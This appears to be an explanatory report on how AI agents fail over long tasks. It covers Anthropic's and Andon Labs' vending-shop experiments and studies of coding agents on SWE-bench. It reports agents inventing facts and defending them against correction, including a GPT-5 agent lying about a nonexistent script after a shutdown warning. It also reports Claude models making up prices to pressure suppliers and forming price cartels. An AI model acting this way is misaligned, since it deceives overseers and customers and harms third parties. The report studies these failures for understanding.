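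Scores have risen a great deal since 2025, but the amounts aren't comparable because the rules, suppliers and scoring have all changed. Better tools and clearer instructions may also explain some of the improvement. GPT-6 Astra leads with an average of $15,515, followed by GPT-6 Sol at $14,428, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Grok 4.7 averaged $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235. The three models in the title each completed six runs.

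Astra could still make much better business decisions. The *Vending-Bench 2* page from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the year. Astra's average is about a quarter of that.

Andon Labs no longer presents meltdowns as a problem of the leading models. According to its leaderboard page, the top performers use their tools at a steady rate all year, with no sign of deterioration. In the June interview, Backlund said that models now "survive the full year all the time", and he agreed that later models had less trouble with breakdowns like the one over the FBI. But surviving the year is a weak test, because an agent could waste several weeks on a spiral, recover and still finish with money left.

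In *Vending-Bench*, a conference talk with the same main title as the paper, Petersson (2026) explained that the company had become more interested in how agents earn their money. For instance, Claude Opus 5.5 made up past prices to bargain with suppliers, and Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its games against competing agents.

High averages alone don't prove that the meltdowns are gone, because four or five excellent runs can offset a disastrous one. The published spreads, however, limit how bad the worst run could have been. Andon Labs gives averages of $15,515 ± $1,074 for Astra and $11,182 ± $2,094 for Opus 5. If the number after the ± is the standard error, which of the usual readings allows the widest variation between runs, then the worst of n runs can be at most n − 1 standard errors below the average. With six runs, no Astra run could have finished below about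 $10,100, which rules out a collapse like Sonnet's in 2025. The limit for Opus 5 is about $700, so one of its runs could have failed almost completely, though nothing suggests that one did.

Less is known about weaker models. Grok 4.3 averaged just $35, well below its starting balance. An agent that never sold anything would run out of money on day 250 from the daily fee alone, so this average might reflect inactivity, bad purchases or dishonest suppliers as easily as spirals. Scores can also drop for harmless reasons. Opus 4.8 did much worse than Opus 4.7, which Petersson attributed to Anthropic removing training meant to develop business skills.

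## False beliefs and mutual escalation in Project Vend

The agents in Vending-Bench had no one to correct them when they misread a delivery. In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs put an agent in charge of a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, where people read its messages and could tell it when it was wrong. In one episode, people corrected the agent several times, and it kept responding with new false claims.

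Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published in June 2025, describes the first phase, which lasted about a month. The shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The agent, which Anthropic nicknamed Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. It chose products, set prices and talked to its customers, who were Anthropic employees, over Slack. Andon Labs workers restocked the shop for an hourly fee. They also posed as the wholesalers without telling Claudius, whose email tool couldn't send real emails.

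Claudius had tools for keeping notes because the shop's full history wouldn't fit in its context. According to its instructions, it was the owner of a vending machine and had a name, an email address and a "home office". The instructions also described it as "a digital agent" and specified that humans could do the physical work.

### The identity episode

On the afternoon of March 31, 2025, Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking with someone named Sarah at Andon Labs. The conversation had never happened, and nobody named Sarah worked there. When an Andon Labs employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find "alternative options for restocking services".

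Lewis-Kraus's New Yorker article *What Is Claude?* gives details that seem to belong to the same dispute, although it doesn't date them or mention Sarah. Customers had complained about missing orders, and Claudius reported an Andon Labs worker to the company's management for unprofessional language. It said it had also phoned the main office to complain. Backlund replied that Andon Labs didn't have a main office and that Claudius had hallucinated the call. Claudius then said it remembered going to the company's headquarters in person, at 742 Evergreen Terrace, which is the address of the cartoon family in *The Simpsons*. In Anthropic's account, Claudius said it had gone there to sign the original contract.

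By the next morning, Claudius was presenting itself as a person and telling customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. One employee apparently went to look for it. In a Slack message reproduced in AI Weirdness' *when a chatbot runs your store*, Claudius apologized to him for being hard to find and claimed to be standing at the machine in those clothes. According to TIME, Claudius added that it would stay until 10:30 a.m.

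When employees objected that a language model cannot wear clothes or deliver items in person, Claudius appeared alarmed about its identity and tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team.

Eventually Claudius worked out that it was April Fools' Day. Its notes then described a meeting with Anthropic security, where it supposedly learned that someone had modified it, as a joke, to believe it was a person. Like the conversation with Sarah, this meeting never happened. Claudius gave the puzzled employees this explanation, stopped claiming to be a person and went back to running the shop.

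### How the false story absorbed corrections

Backlund corrected Claudius, explaining that it could not have phoned the main office because there wasn't one. Accepting this would have given Claudius grounds to doubt the rest of its complaint. Instead, it kept its story and added another false claim, that it had visited the office. This addressed Backlund's objection but required Claudius to have a body, as did its promise to deliver orders in a blazer the next morning.

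The emails to security may have followed the same pattern. An agent that believes it is a person could see colleagues' insistence otherwise as evidence of tampering. Anthropic doesn't quote the emails, so this is a guess about their contents.

The way the harness handled history could have made the false memories harder to reject. Claudius could see only part of its past, so a missing record of a conversation with Sarah was weak evidence that the conversation never happened. A note about an imaginary meeting also looks the same as a note about a real one when the model reads it later. Neither point explains why the model invented Sarah.

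Claudius dropped one false belief by adopting another, whereas the Gemini 2.0 Flash agent in Vending-Bench recovered by noticing the date on a real email and correcting its mistake about the delivery. The April Fools' story perhaps worked because it let Claudius agree that it wasn't a person without treating its earlier messages as its own errors. This explanation would have been less available on any other date, and the episode might have lasted longer.

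Anthropic says it doesn't understand what triggered the confusion or how Claudius recovered. It acknowledges that the setup was somewhat deceptive, for instance because Claudius had been told it was using email when it was using Slack, but it doesn't claim that this was the cause. It also presents the episode as an example of how unpredictable models can be in long-context settings. With one episode and no comparable run with a shorter history, nobody can tell whether the length mattered. When a reporter later asked about the blazer in CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test*, Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that ran the project, said, "We just genuinely don't know."

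The FBI incident in that article's title did not happen in the shop. CBS News calls the agent Claudius but places the incident in a simulation before the shop opened. The $2 fee and the wording of the complaint match the Claude 3.5 Sonnet run in Vending-Bench.

### When corrections worked and when they didn't last

Agents don't usually defend a false claim for this long. According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025), they usually apologize and correct themselves once someone challenges them. The report covers seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, with six models and more than 500 users. It presents its examples as notable cases, shortens some of the conversations and doesn't count how often corrections fail.

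In one of its exceptions, an agent running on GPT-5 said that it filled Amazon shopping carts with an internal script, which didn't exist. When someone from Andon Labs asked about the script, the agent described the stored login and listed the steps. Asked whether it was lying, it replied that nobody could find the script in the list of tools because it ran on a separate server. It then gave the script a name and five inputs. Even after a warning that Andon Labs might shut the agent down, it only offered to stop using the script.

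Andon Labs considers this closer to intentional deception than to an ordinary mistake. Either way, the GPT-5 agent expanded its story as Claudius had, by adding an explanation for each piece of contrary evidence. But it remained calm and businesslike throughout, so an agent can maintain a false story after being corrected without showing any alarm.

Another agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, did change course. It had started a "Happy Hour" in which everything cost $1, including a Tesla Cybertruck. After someone questioned whether the business could afford this, the agent compared costs of about $493,345 with revenue of $40 and asked Andon Labs for guidance. It eventually canceled the orders. Andon Labs found more generally that reminding agents of their profit goal and asking them to consider whether a plan was feasible helped keep them on track.

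The Happy Hour question pointed the agent to figures it could add up itself, whereas Backlund had offered Claudius only his word against its apparent memory. This may partly explain why only the Happy Hour correction worked, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the GPT-5 agent could have checked its own tools.

Claudius also accepted some corrections and later reversed them. An employee asked why it gave Anthropic staff a 25 percent discount when they made up 99 percent of its customers. Claudius called this an excellent point and, after more discussion, announced a plan to simplify its prices and eliminate discount codes. Within days it was offering discounts again.

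This resembles thrashing, because Claudius returned to a policy it had already agreed was a mistake. A search for exact repeats would probably miss it, since different people worded the requests differently.

Claudius may have lost track of its decision, since Anthropic says learning and memory were substantial problems in the first phase. Or it may have still had the decision in its context and given in anyway. Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests. Kevin Troy, who worked on the project, told TIME that Claudius often responded to appeals to fairness, such as a customer's complaint that someone else had received a discount code. Checking what was in Claudius's context when it granted each new discount might show which explanation is right, but Anthropic did not publish such an analysis.

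The shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to just under $800 during the month, according to TIME. Discounts account for part of that loss, but Anthropic attributes the steepest drop to a large order of metal cubes, mostly tungsten, which Claudius sold for less than it had paid.

### Adding a chief executive

For the second phase, Anthropic gave Claudius a manager, an agent named Seymour Cash that acted as chief executive, set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions (Anthropic, *Project Vend*, December 2025). The two agents discussed the business in their own Slack channel. Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4, and later on Sonnet 4.5. Seymour used the same underlying model.

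Seymour was supposed to stop Claudius from giving money away. After it arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80 percent and the number of free items by half. But Seymour approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. Anthropic thinks the business may have become profitable in spite of Seymour, which shared many of Claudius's blind spots.

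Anthropic staff sometimes arrived in the morning to find that the agents had been talking all night. In one exchange, Seymour announced "ETERNAL TRANSCENDENCE INFINITE COMPLETE" and described the past 12 hours and 47 minutes as progress from $0 to "$527+infinite pipeline across 4 continents". Claudius called this perfect, repeated the phrase three times, added an "ultimate final confirmation" and listed 27 notes documenting the journey. Anthropic compares the exchange to what it called a "spiritual bliss attractor state" in its Claude 4 documentation.

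Both agents kept declaring the conversation finished, but each declaration gave the other a message to answer. Neither had a customer waiting or an error to fix. Because the agents agreed with each other at every step, this spiral didn't need a perceived emergency, unlike those in Vending-Bench.

A milder exchange in Andon Labs' report shows how agents that agree with each other can also come to treat a guess as fact. After a customer suggested stocking gym membership cards, an operations agent wrote to the chief executive that the idea "could generate" more than $500 a month with no risk, and promised to research it within two hours. Before either agent had done the research, the chief executive dropped the "could" and replied that $500 a month with no risk meant "EMPIRE TRANSFORMATION".

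Andon Labs found that agents consistently wrote longer, less professional messages to each other than to customers. It doesn't name the company where these agents worked, but the company had two operations agents and a chief executive, which matches Project Vend, where a third agent, Clothius, made custom merchandise. The two reports may describe the same agents, so they shouldn't count as independent evidence that pairs of agents escalate.

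An agent could also escalate on its own. In Andon Labs' most extreme example, the chief executive agent did so in its own reasoning. Customers wanted refunds, which Andon Labs staff processed by hand, and the staff had not responded for about half an hour. The agent correctly noted that the refund task was blocked, but then described the delay as a "nuclear payment apocalypse" and the annihilation of its empire. It also created many useless notes and tasks in the same style. Andon Labs warns that in extreme cases this sense of urgency stops agents from using their tools efficiently.

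The violent language didn't lead to equally drastic actions. Andon Labs saw no agent that talked of empires take a step to seize power, and no operations agent tried to overrule the chief executive in months of operation. The language was still a problem because an agent that fills its records with imaginary catastrophes has less attention left for routine work such as refunds.

None of this shows that two agents escalate more often than one. Anthropic doesn't report how many nights the agents spent this way, and it didn't run the same shop without Seymour for comparison. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) compares models, but on conflict rather than mutual praise. When three copies of a model received incompatible programming tasks, 98 percent of the Claude Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or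 without a settlement.

### What improved the shop

According to Anthropic, more forceful instructions eventually stopped most of the overnight conversations, and better instructions also reduced the unwise discounts. One of the most effective changes was requiring Claudius to check the price and delivery time with its research tools before answering a request for a new product. Its quotes became higher and its delivery estimates longer, but both were more realistic. Other tools showed it what it had paid for each item, tracked its customers and let it set reminders.

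These changes let Claudius consult facts when making a decision, so it depended less on remembering what it had resolved to do earlier. Seymour added another opinion from the same model. Clothius was more useful than Seymour, which Anthropic attributes partly to its having a separate job that let Claudius concentrate on food and drinks.

Weeks with a negative profit margin became rare as the second phase went on. Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions over the same period, so it can't say how much each one contributed. Customers also behaved differently, as many had grown tired of pressing Claudius for discounts and had moved on to other tricks, such as trying to buy gold bars below market value.

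## Repairs that do not converge in software-engineering agents

Claudius gave more realistic quotes once it had to look up prices before answering. A coding agent can check its work even more easily, by running a test after every edit. Even so, some agents spend dozens of steps on a repair that needs only one or two lines and finish no closer to a solution.

### The repair cycle

A repair usually has five stages:

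1. Reproduce: the agent runs or writes a test that makes the bug appear.
2. Locate: it searches and reads the code until it has a diagnosis, an explanation of which code causes the bug and why.
3. Edit: it changes that code.
4. Test: it runs the first test again, and ideally the project's own tests too, which can reveal whether the edit broke something else.
5. Revise: if a test fails, it decides which earlier stage to go back to.

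A repair converges when each failed test rules out a possible explanation. If a test still fails after an edit because the checkout total is $60.00, the edit may contain a mistake, the agent may have changed the wrong function, or the test may be faulty. A repair stalls when the agent keeps returning to one stage while the fault lies in another, for example when it rewrites an edit five times although the diagnosis was wrong.

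Most research on repairs that do not converge uses SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. The agent receives a report and the project's code, and submits a patch, a set of changes to the code. The benchmark then runs tests on the patched program. Researchers can also compare the patch with the reference patch, the project developers' own repair. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that software engineers checked. In this research, an agent's name often refers to its harness. SWE-agent and OpenHands, for instance, are open-source harnesses that can run many models.

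Bouzenia and Pradel (2025), in *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, read 120 runs and labeled by hand how each step related to the one before. Larger studies rely mostly on software to classify the runs. Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour*, counted steps and compared patches with the reference, while Chen, Ma and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Final Code*, extracted the error messages that agents received. Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, classified every step by its purpose and result. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Coherence Collapse*, traced which files and functions each agent read and edited. Only three of these studies measured repetition across their runs:

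| Study | Agents | Runs | Measure of repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouzenia and Pradel | RepairAgent, AutoCodeRover, OpenHands | 120 | The same action twice in a row |
| Majgaonkar and colleagues | OpenHands, SWE-agent, Prometheus | about 2,200 | None |
| Chen, Ma and Jiang | 8 agents from the SWE-bench leaderboard | 3,977 | The same error message again in one run |
| Mehtiyev and Assunção | 19 agents with 8 harnesses and 14 models | 9,374 | None |
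| Kim and colleagues | SWE-agent, OpenHands and LiveSWEAgent with 7 models | 16,758 | Three or more edits to a file that needed repair (SWE-agent only) |

The other findings concern failure in general. An agent can fail without repeating anything, for instance by submitting a single wrong edit.

### A wrong diagnosis that the agent never reopens

SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, once gave a wrong answer when it divided certain polynomials. Majgaonkar and colleagues compared how three agents approached this bug. SWE-agent fixed it by adding a check to the division itself. Prometheus and OpenHands instead attributed the bug to the way a related function handled symbols.

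Prometheus's change made the program call itself until it hit a limit, so the agent added more code to handle that error. It reasoned about the errors several times without reconsidering its diagnosis. OpenHands fixed a series of increasingly unrelated errors until its own tests gave the expected output, but the patch failed the project's test for division. In both runs, the new errors came from the agent's own changes, so fixing them revealed little about the original bug.

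An agent can also understand a bug and still choose the wrong place to repair it. The plotting library Matplotlib doubles a figure's resolution on high-resolution screens. A bug made it save the doubled value with the figure, so the resolution doubled each time a user saved and reopened the file, from 200 to 400 to 800. The developers' three-line repair restores the original value before saving. The best agent worked for 61 steps and identified the doubling, but it tried to prevent it by editing four files of display code.

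Mehtiyev and Assunção studied 19 agents and found 12 tasks that none of them solved, even though each reference patch changed at most ten lines in one file. The best-performing agents found the right file in all 12 tasks and edited it in 10. Mehtiyev and Assunção attribute 10 of the failures to poor judgment about which part of the program should change.

Kim and colleagues found something similar on a larger scale. In 60 to 69 percent of the five more capable models' failed runs on SWE-bench Verified with SWE-agent and OpenHands, the agent had edited the correct functions, meaning at least half of those changed by the reference patch. This finding doesn't show how often agents repeated failed repairs, because it counts an agent that made one wrong edit the same as one that made twenty.

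The figure also depends on the benchmark. On PolyBench Verified, which includes Java, JavaScript and TypeScript, the same models with these two harnesses reached that point in only 21 to 34 percent of their failures. In more of the failures, the agents never opened the right files or never read the right functions. So finding the right code is still a common problem, at least outside the Python projects in SWE-bench.

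One possible remedy is to tell the agent to reconsider its diagnosis. OpenHands' instructions include advice to step back and consider five to seven possible sources of the problem, while SWE-agent's much shorter instructions do not. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 53.0 percent of the tasks with OpenHands and 33.6 percent with SWE-agent. The gap was much smaller for Claude 4 Sonnet, which solved 70.4 percent with OpenHands and 66.6 percent with SWE-agent. The two harnesses also have different tools, so the advice may not explain the older model's gain.

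### Edits that keep breaking the code

Some agents never find out whether their diagnosis is right, because they cannot produce an edit that runs. Mehtiyev and Assunção give an example from the Django web framework. In the task django-15863, a function for displaying numbers lost digits from very precise decimals. The repair takes one line, but three of the 19 agents failed to make it.

Mehtiyev and Assunção compare two runs that used the SWE-agent harness. With Claude 4 Sonnet, the agent took 37 actions to read the code, reproduce the bug, make a single edit, check the result several times and submit a correct patch. With GPT-4, the agent took 36 actions. It found the right file but then edited it repeatedly, producing 28 syntax errors, and never ran the project's test suite.

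Python cannot run code that contains a syntax error, so the agent could not learn from any of the 28 errors whether its idea for the repair was any good. It was stuck at the edit stage, where each failure showed only a mistake in the syntax of its code.

Two runs of the same length can differ completely, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of checking. GPT-4 is a much older model, and with this harness it solved 22.6 percent of all tasks, compared with 66.6 percent for Claude 4 Sonnet. Claude's greater ability may partly explain both its single careful edit and its success.

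Syntax errors also recurred in Chen, Ma and Jiang's study, which counted an error as recurring if an agent received the same error message more than once on the same task. Of 61 distinct syntax errors, 21 recurred, about five times each on average. Half of the 18 indentation errors recurred, compared with 14 percent of the 785 errors about missing modules, which agents evidently found easier to resolve.

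This measure tracks thrashing more closely than the exact-repeat rule does, because it catches an agent that changes its edit but gets the same error. Like an exact repeat, a recurring error can be harmless, for example when an agent reproduces a crash on purpose and sees it again after its first attempted repair.

In that study, agents solved about the same share of tasks whether they encountered errors (54.6 percent) or not (54.4 percent). But the success rate fell to 37.2 percent with 11 to 15 errors and to 22.6 percent with more than 20. As with loops, task difficulty could explain part of this decline, and Chen, Ma and Jiang did not control for it.

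Yang, Jimenez and colleagues reported an early version of this problem in *SWE-agent* (2024), the paper that introduced the harness. With GPT-4 Turbo, an attempt to edit a file had a 90.5 percent chance of eventually succeeding, but only a 57.2 percent chance after one failed edit. Part of the difference must come from difficult edits, which are more likely to fail the first time. These early figures are a poor guide to current models.

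An agent can fail repeatedly and still reach a working repair. Mehtiyev and Assunção compare two 32-step runs on a task from Astropy, an astronomy library. An agent with Kimi K2 read the code first, went through a series of failed patches and then reached a passing test. An agent with GPT-4 started editing at the first step and alternated between edits and runtime errors until the end. Midway through, someone counting only failed tests might have had trouble telling the two runs apart.

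Across all 19 agents, those that waited longer before their first edit tended to solve more tasks (correlation 0.68), and those that spent more of their first ten steps editing tended to solve fewer (correlation −0.78). The stronger models were also the ones that read before editing, so these comparisons between agents don't show that a weak model would do better if its harness made it wait.

### Faulty tests and unchecked claims

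A reproduction test is useful only if it fails because of the bug. Suppose the checkout agent writes a test for a customer whose status is "Member", with a capital letter. That customer already gets the discount, so the test passes before the repair and would still pass after any harmless edit. Bouzenia and Pradel found that OpenHands sometimes wrote reproduction tests without checking that they revealed the bug.

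When an agent's own test passes a faulty patch, it usually ends the run too early instead of prolonging it, because the agent submits once the test passes. In the 12 simple tasks that no agent solved, the agents' patches passed their own tests but failed the benchmark's. Chen, Ma and Jiang found that most of the failed patches in their study produced Python errors during the benchmark's tests, and concluded that the agents had misjudged their patches and stopped too soon.

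An agent can also make a run much longer by wrongly concluding that a correct fix has failed. In one of Bouzenia and Pradel's examples, RepairAgent, which used GPT-3.5, was working on a bug in a Java compression library. At iteration 5 it wrote that its fix was successful and all tests had passed. It then tried to refine the fix but submitted an empty one. At iteration 6 it wrote that its previous fixes had not worked, and it kept going until iteration 38, although it already had the correct patch.

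RepairAgent's design requires a test after every fix, so a lack of testing cannot explain its failures. Its failed runs often contained a series of proposed fixes. Its reasoning frequently included sentences like "The previous fix failed, I need to suggest a new one", without explaining why the fix had failed. The agent used the test result to decide to try again, but not to choose the next fix.

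Bouzenia and Pradel also labeled an action as a repeat if it did the same thing as the action immediately before it, even in different words. In RepairAgent's failed runs, 11.3 percent of consecutive action pairs were repeats, compared with 5.3 percent in its successful runs. The figures were 7.3 and 0 percent for AutoCodeRover, and 1.3 and 0.5 percent for OpenHands. All three agents repeated themselves more when they failed, but each had only about ten successful runs in the sample, so the sizes of these gaps are uncertain.

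Some agents made several fixes in a row without testing any of them. The version of AutoCodeRover in the study did this by design, since its normal procedure ended once it applied a patch. In Mehtiyev and Assunção's data, agents that spent more of their steps on validation tended to solve more tasks, with a correlation of 0.50. But the Trae agent with the Doubao model solved 78.5 percent of tasks while spending about 0.1 percent of its steps on validation. A strong model can evidently write correct patches without testing them, but it then has no way to detect incorrect ones.

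### Reaching a correct repair and losing it

Kim and colleagues examined 914 failed SWE-agent runs in which the agent had edited the correct functions. They classified 39.7 percent of these as coherence collapse, in which an agent reaches the right code and then abandons or damages its progress. The category includes 266 runs of what they call confused thrashing and 97 in which the agent wrote a nearly correct repair and later spoiled it.

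In one of the thrashing runs, GPT-5 tried to fix a Django bug about two-digit years in web dates. The agent edited the right file at turn 22 and reworked its edit at turn 28. At turns 34 and 42, the editing tool could not find the text the agent wanted to replace, because the earlier edits had changed it. The agent then gave up on the file and submitted a change to an unrelated one. Rereading the file would have shown the agent the current text, as with the miscopied line in the checkout example.

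Qwen3-32B lost a correct repair on another Django bug, in which text fields without a maximum length caused an error. At turn 34 the agent wrote exactly the code in the reference patch. Fourteen turns later it tried the same repair again by replacing a larger block of text, and accidentally deleted a line that the field needed. The patch it finally submitted contained only a script for reproducing the bug.

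Kim and colleagues ran the benchmark's tests on the version from turn 34, and it passed. Four other intermediate versions that matched the reference exactly also passed, and saved checkpoints could have preserved all five. Another 25 of the 97 runs came close to the reference, but 66 matched it only partly, so "near-correct" overstates how close most of these runs came.

Kim and colleagues describe thrashing agents as making at least three edits to the right file, none of which survive into the final patch. The published rule, however, counts the edits and measures their overlap with the reference, without checking whether they survive. The thrashing count could therefore include agents that steadily build a wrong solution in three edits, as well as those that keep undoing their work. A second researcher labeled 100 of the failures without seeing the software's labels and agreed with them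 on the broad category in 90. This supports the consistency of the labels, but the researcher used the same definitions.

Thrashing rose from 10.5 percent of failures in the shortest quarter of runs to 52.9 percent in the longest. This increase is partly automatic, since a long run has more room for three edits and an agent that thrashes lengthens its run. Lost repairs stayed at 10 to 11 percent regardless of run length, so they don't seem to result simply from the agent working too long.

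### How an imaginary class led to 693 changed lines

Surge AI, a company that sells training data and evaluation services to AI developers, has published a detailed account of a repair that went wrong. The bug was again in Astropy, which ignored the user's chosen number formats when saving a table as a web page. The reference patch adds two lines. Surge AI gave the task to agents running Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, which could use only a command line.

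The Gemini agent quickly found the right file and printed it. The file was long, so the terminal showed only the beginning and the end, with a warning that the middle was missing. The agent wrote that it had reviewed the code and that the part responsible for web pages inherited its behavior from a class named BaseWriter, which did not exist.

Over the next few turns, the agent invented a number-formatting method for BaseWriter, including the method's code. It then based its repair on this invented code, replacing one function call with another. The new function existed, but it didn't do what the agent assumed.

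The agent needed a line number to make the change. It wrote commands in its reasoning and made up the terminal's responses, which put the line at 365, then 364, then 362. The line was at 440. An error eventually led the agent to run a real search and find the correct position, but the agent kept the repair it had designed without seeing the code.

Python then reported that the new function accepted one argument but had received two, which was direct evidence against the diagnosis. The agent wondered whether something had altered the function, and continued. For 22 turns it tried to fix whichever error had appeared last, including a series of indentation errors caused by its own editing commands, while insisting that "the core logic" of its repair was sound. After 39 turns and 693 modified lines, it gave up and blamed the indentation errors, but fixing them would only have put a faulty repair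 into the file.

The Claude agent made a similar mistake at the start, assuming relationships between classes that did not exist. When its code crashed, it went back to investigate the library and found the correct repair. The GPT-5 agent noticed that part of the file was missing, read that part and solved the task on its first attempt. The Claude agent treated an error as a reason to doubt its diagnosis, whereas the Gemini agent adjusted its explanation just enough to fit each error, as Claudius had done in the shop.

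The Gemini run is better described as thrashing than as a spiral, which is Surge AI's term, because the agent never left its task or raised an alarm, and its later edits were no more extreme than its earlier ones. Surge AI calls the case extreme, and it has a commercial interest in showing that experts who read trajectories can find what benchmark scores miss. The account shows how one wrong guess can sustain a long failure, but not how often this happens or which model is most prone to it.

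### Whether long runs fail more often

A long run may be a sign that the agent is stuck. Majgaonkar and colleagues found that failed runs were 12.6 to 82.5 percent longer than successful ones for all three agents they studied. In Bouzenia and Pradel's sample, RepairAgent's failed runs averaged 40 iterations, compared with 22 for its successful runs.

The RepairAgent gap arises because the agent stops when it finds a fix and otherwise continues up to a limit of 40 iterations.

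Task difficulty also complicates the comparison, as it does for loops, because hard tasks take more steps even when the agent succeeds. Mehtiyev and Assunção could examine this because nearly all of their 19 agents had attempted all 500 tasks. For all 19 agents, failures were longer than the same agent's successes on other tasks, by 14.0 to 111.9 percent.

The result reversed when different agents were compared on the same task, and longer runs failed slightly less often. On the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't, successful runs averaged 44.0 steps and failed runs 39.6. The successful runs were longer on 63 percent of these tasks.

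Both of Mehtiyev and Assunção's results could occur even if the number of steps had no effect, so they do not show that extra steps help. Comparing agents on the same task removes the effect of difficulty but introduces differences between the agents, and a more capable agent may also be more thorough.

Suppose a thorough agent takes 40 steps on each easy task and solves 90 percent of them, and takes 60 steps on each hard task and solves 50 percent. A hasty agent takes 20 steps on each easy task and solves 60 percent, and takes 40 steps on each hard task and solves 10 percent. With equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, each agent's failures are longer on average than its successes, at 57 steps versus 47 for the thorough agent and 34 versus 23 for the hasty one. But when exactly one of the two agents solves a given hard task, nine times out of ten it will be the thorough agent, whose run is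 20 steps longer.

Isolating the effect of length would take many runs by the same agent on the same task, and Mehtiyev and Assunção had only one.

They advise against using length alone to detect failures, which is sound advice for comparing agents. For a team that runs a single agent, an unusually long run is at least a hint that the task is hard for that agent, because all 19 agents took longer when they failed. But the team can't tell from the step count whether the agent is ruling out wrong ideas, as the agent with Kimi K2 did, or making its twenty-eighth syntax error.

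## How failed attempts in the context produce further failures

A failed edit that stays in the context can help an agent by ruling out one idea, but it can also serve as an example that the model imitates. Researchers can't tell from an ordinary run which effect is stronger, so they have changed what the context contains and compared the results.

### Why a model continues its own mistakes

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in existing text. Good predictions usually continue the pattern of the text so far. If a page contains five arithmetic mistakes, another is more likely than on a page with none. Later training teaches the model to follow instructions and complete tasks, but it doesn't always remove the tendency to continue patterns. Developers wouldn't want to remove it altogether, because it also lets a model learn a task from a few examples in its instructions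 (in-context learning).

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured a simple form of the problem in *Learning to Break the Loop*. They trained a 750-million-parameter model, small by current standards, on Wikipedia articles. They repeated a sentence up to 100 times in the model's context and recorded the probability of each word in the next copy. For instance, they compared the probability of "oranges" after "I love oranges. I love" with its probability after "I love" alone.

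One earlier copy of a sentence raised the probability of more than 90 percent of its tokens. More copies raised the probabilities further, until they leveled off near a ceiling. This happened even with strings of random words, though ordinary sentences, which started out more probable, reached the ceiling sooner. The model hadn't learned this from repetitive writing, since back-to-back repeats of a sentence are extremely rare in the articles it was trained on.

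A model tends to write sentences to which it assigns high probability, which makes them especially easy to repeat. Xu and colleagues found that the model got stuck repeating itself when it always generated the most probable next token, without the randomness that most agents use.

The same effect could apply to tool calls. By the third "text not found" error, the checkout agent's context contains three copies of the same miscopied edit. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studies small models that repeat a call just after seeing it fail. It measures copying within trajectories and groups it with the effect Xu and colleagues found.

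Models can also copy the approach of earlier answers in their context. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha, Arun and colleagues told Gemma3 models to think step by step before each answer. When the earlier answers in the context showed no reasoning steps, the models stopped writing them after a few turns, despite the instruction.

### What a constant error rate would predict

Long tasks would be difficult even if errors had no effect on later steps. If a model completes each step correctly with probability p, it completes t steps without a mistake with probability pᵗ. Sinha and colleagues define the horizon H as the number of steps at which this probability falls to a chosen success rate s:

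H = ln(s) / ln(p)

With p = 0.99 and s = 0.5, the horizon is 69 steps, and with p = 0.999 it is 693. Raising step accuracy by less than one percentage point therefore makes the horizon ten times as long, which is why Sinha and colleagues argue that short tests can make progress look slower than it is.

The formula assumes that every step has the same chance of success, whatever happened before, and that the model never corrects a mistake. But a model tends to err more often when the context contains its own earlier errors. This tendency, called self-conditioning, contradicts the first assumption.

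Suppose an agent errs on 1 percent of steps until its first mistake and on 5 percent of steps after it. Over 100 steps, its chance of making no mistakes is still 37 percent, because the higher rate applies only after the first one. But the expected number of errors rises from 1 to about 2.5. Self-conditioning therefore makes little difference to a task that a single error ruins, but matters much more to a coding agent, which can usually still complete its task after a failed edit if it recovers.

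### Editing the record of earlier answers

Sinha and colleagues looked for self-conditioning with a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a list of 100 common words, each with a number between −99 and 99. On each turn it gets one word and must add that word's number to a running total. If "alarm" is worth 88, "coach" −31 and "doubt" −64, the correct answers are 88, 57 and −7.

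All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, which only requires looking up a number because the total starts at zero. Even so, the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B without reasoning, made an error within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on individual turns also kept falling as the task went on.

The two likely causes were the growing length of the context and the buildup of the model's own mistakes in it. To separate them, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the new number properly to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so one error didn't automatically make every later answer count as wrong.

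The models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start even when the history was entirely correct, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in a history of the same length rose. Limiting the context to the most recent turns improved performance, which is consistent with earlier errors leading to later ones.

Larger models such as Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they still became less accurate as the researchers added wrong answers to it. Sinha and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at continuing the text they are given, including text full of mistakes.

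The Qwen3 reasoning models were different. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong.

### Contextual drag

In the running-sum task, each earlier error involves a different word from the one the model has to add next. An agent that retries a repair faces a harder situation, because its context contains a failed solution to the problem it is still trying to solve. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 reasoning models in a similar situation. The term "contextual drag" means that a failed attempt pulls new attempts towards a similar structure and similar errors.

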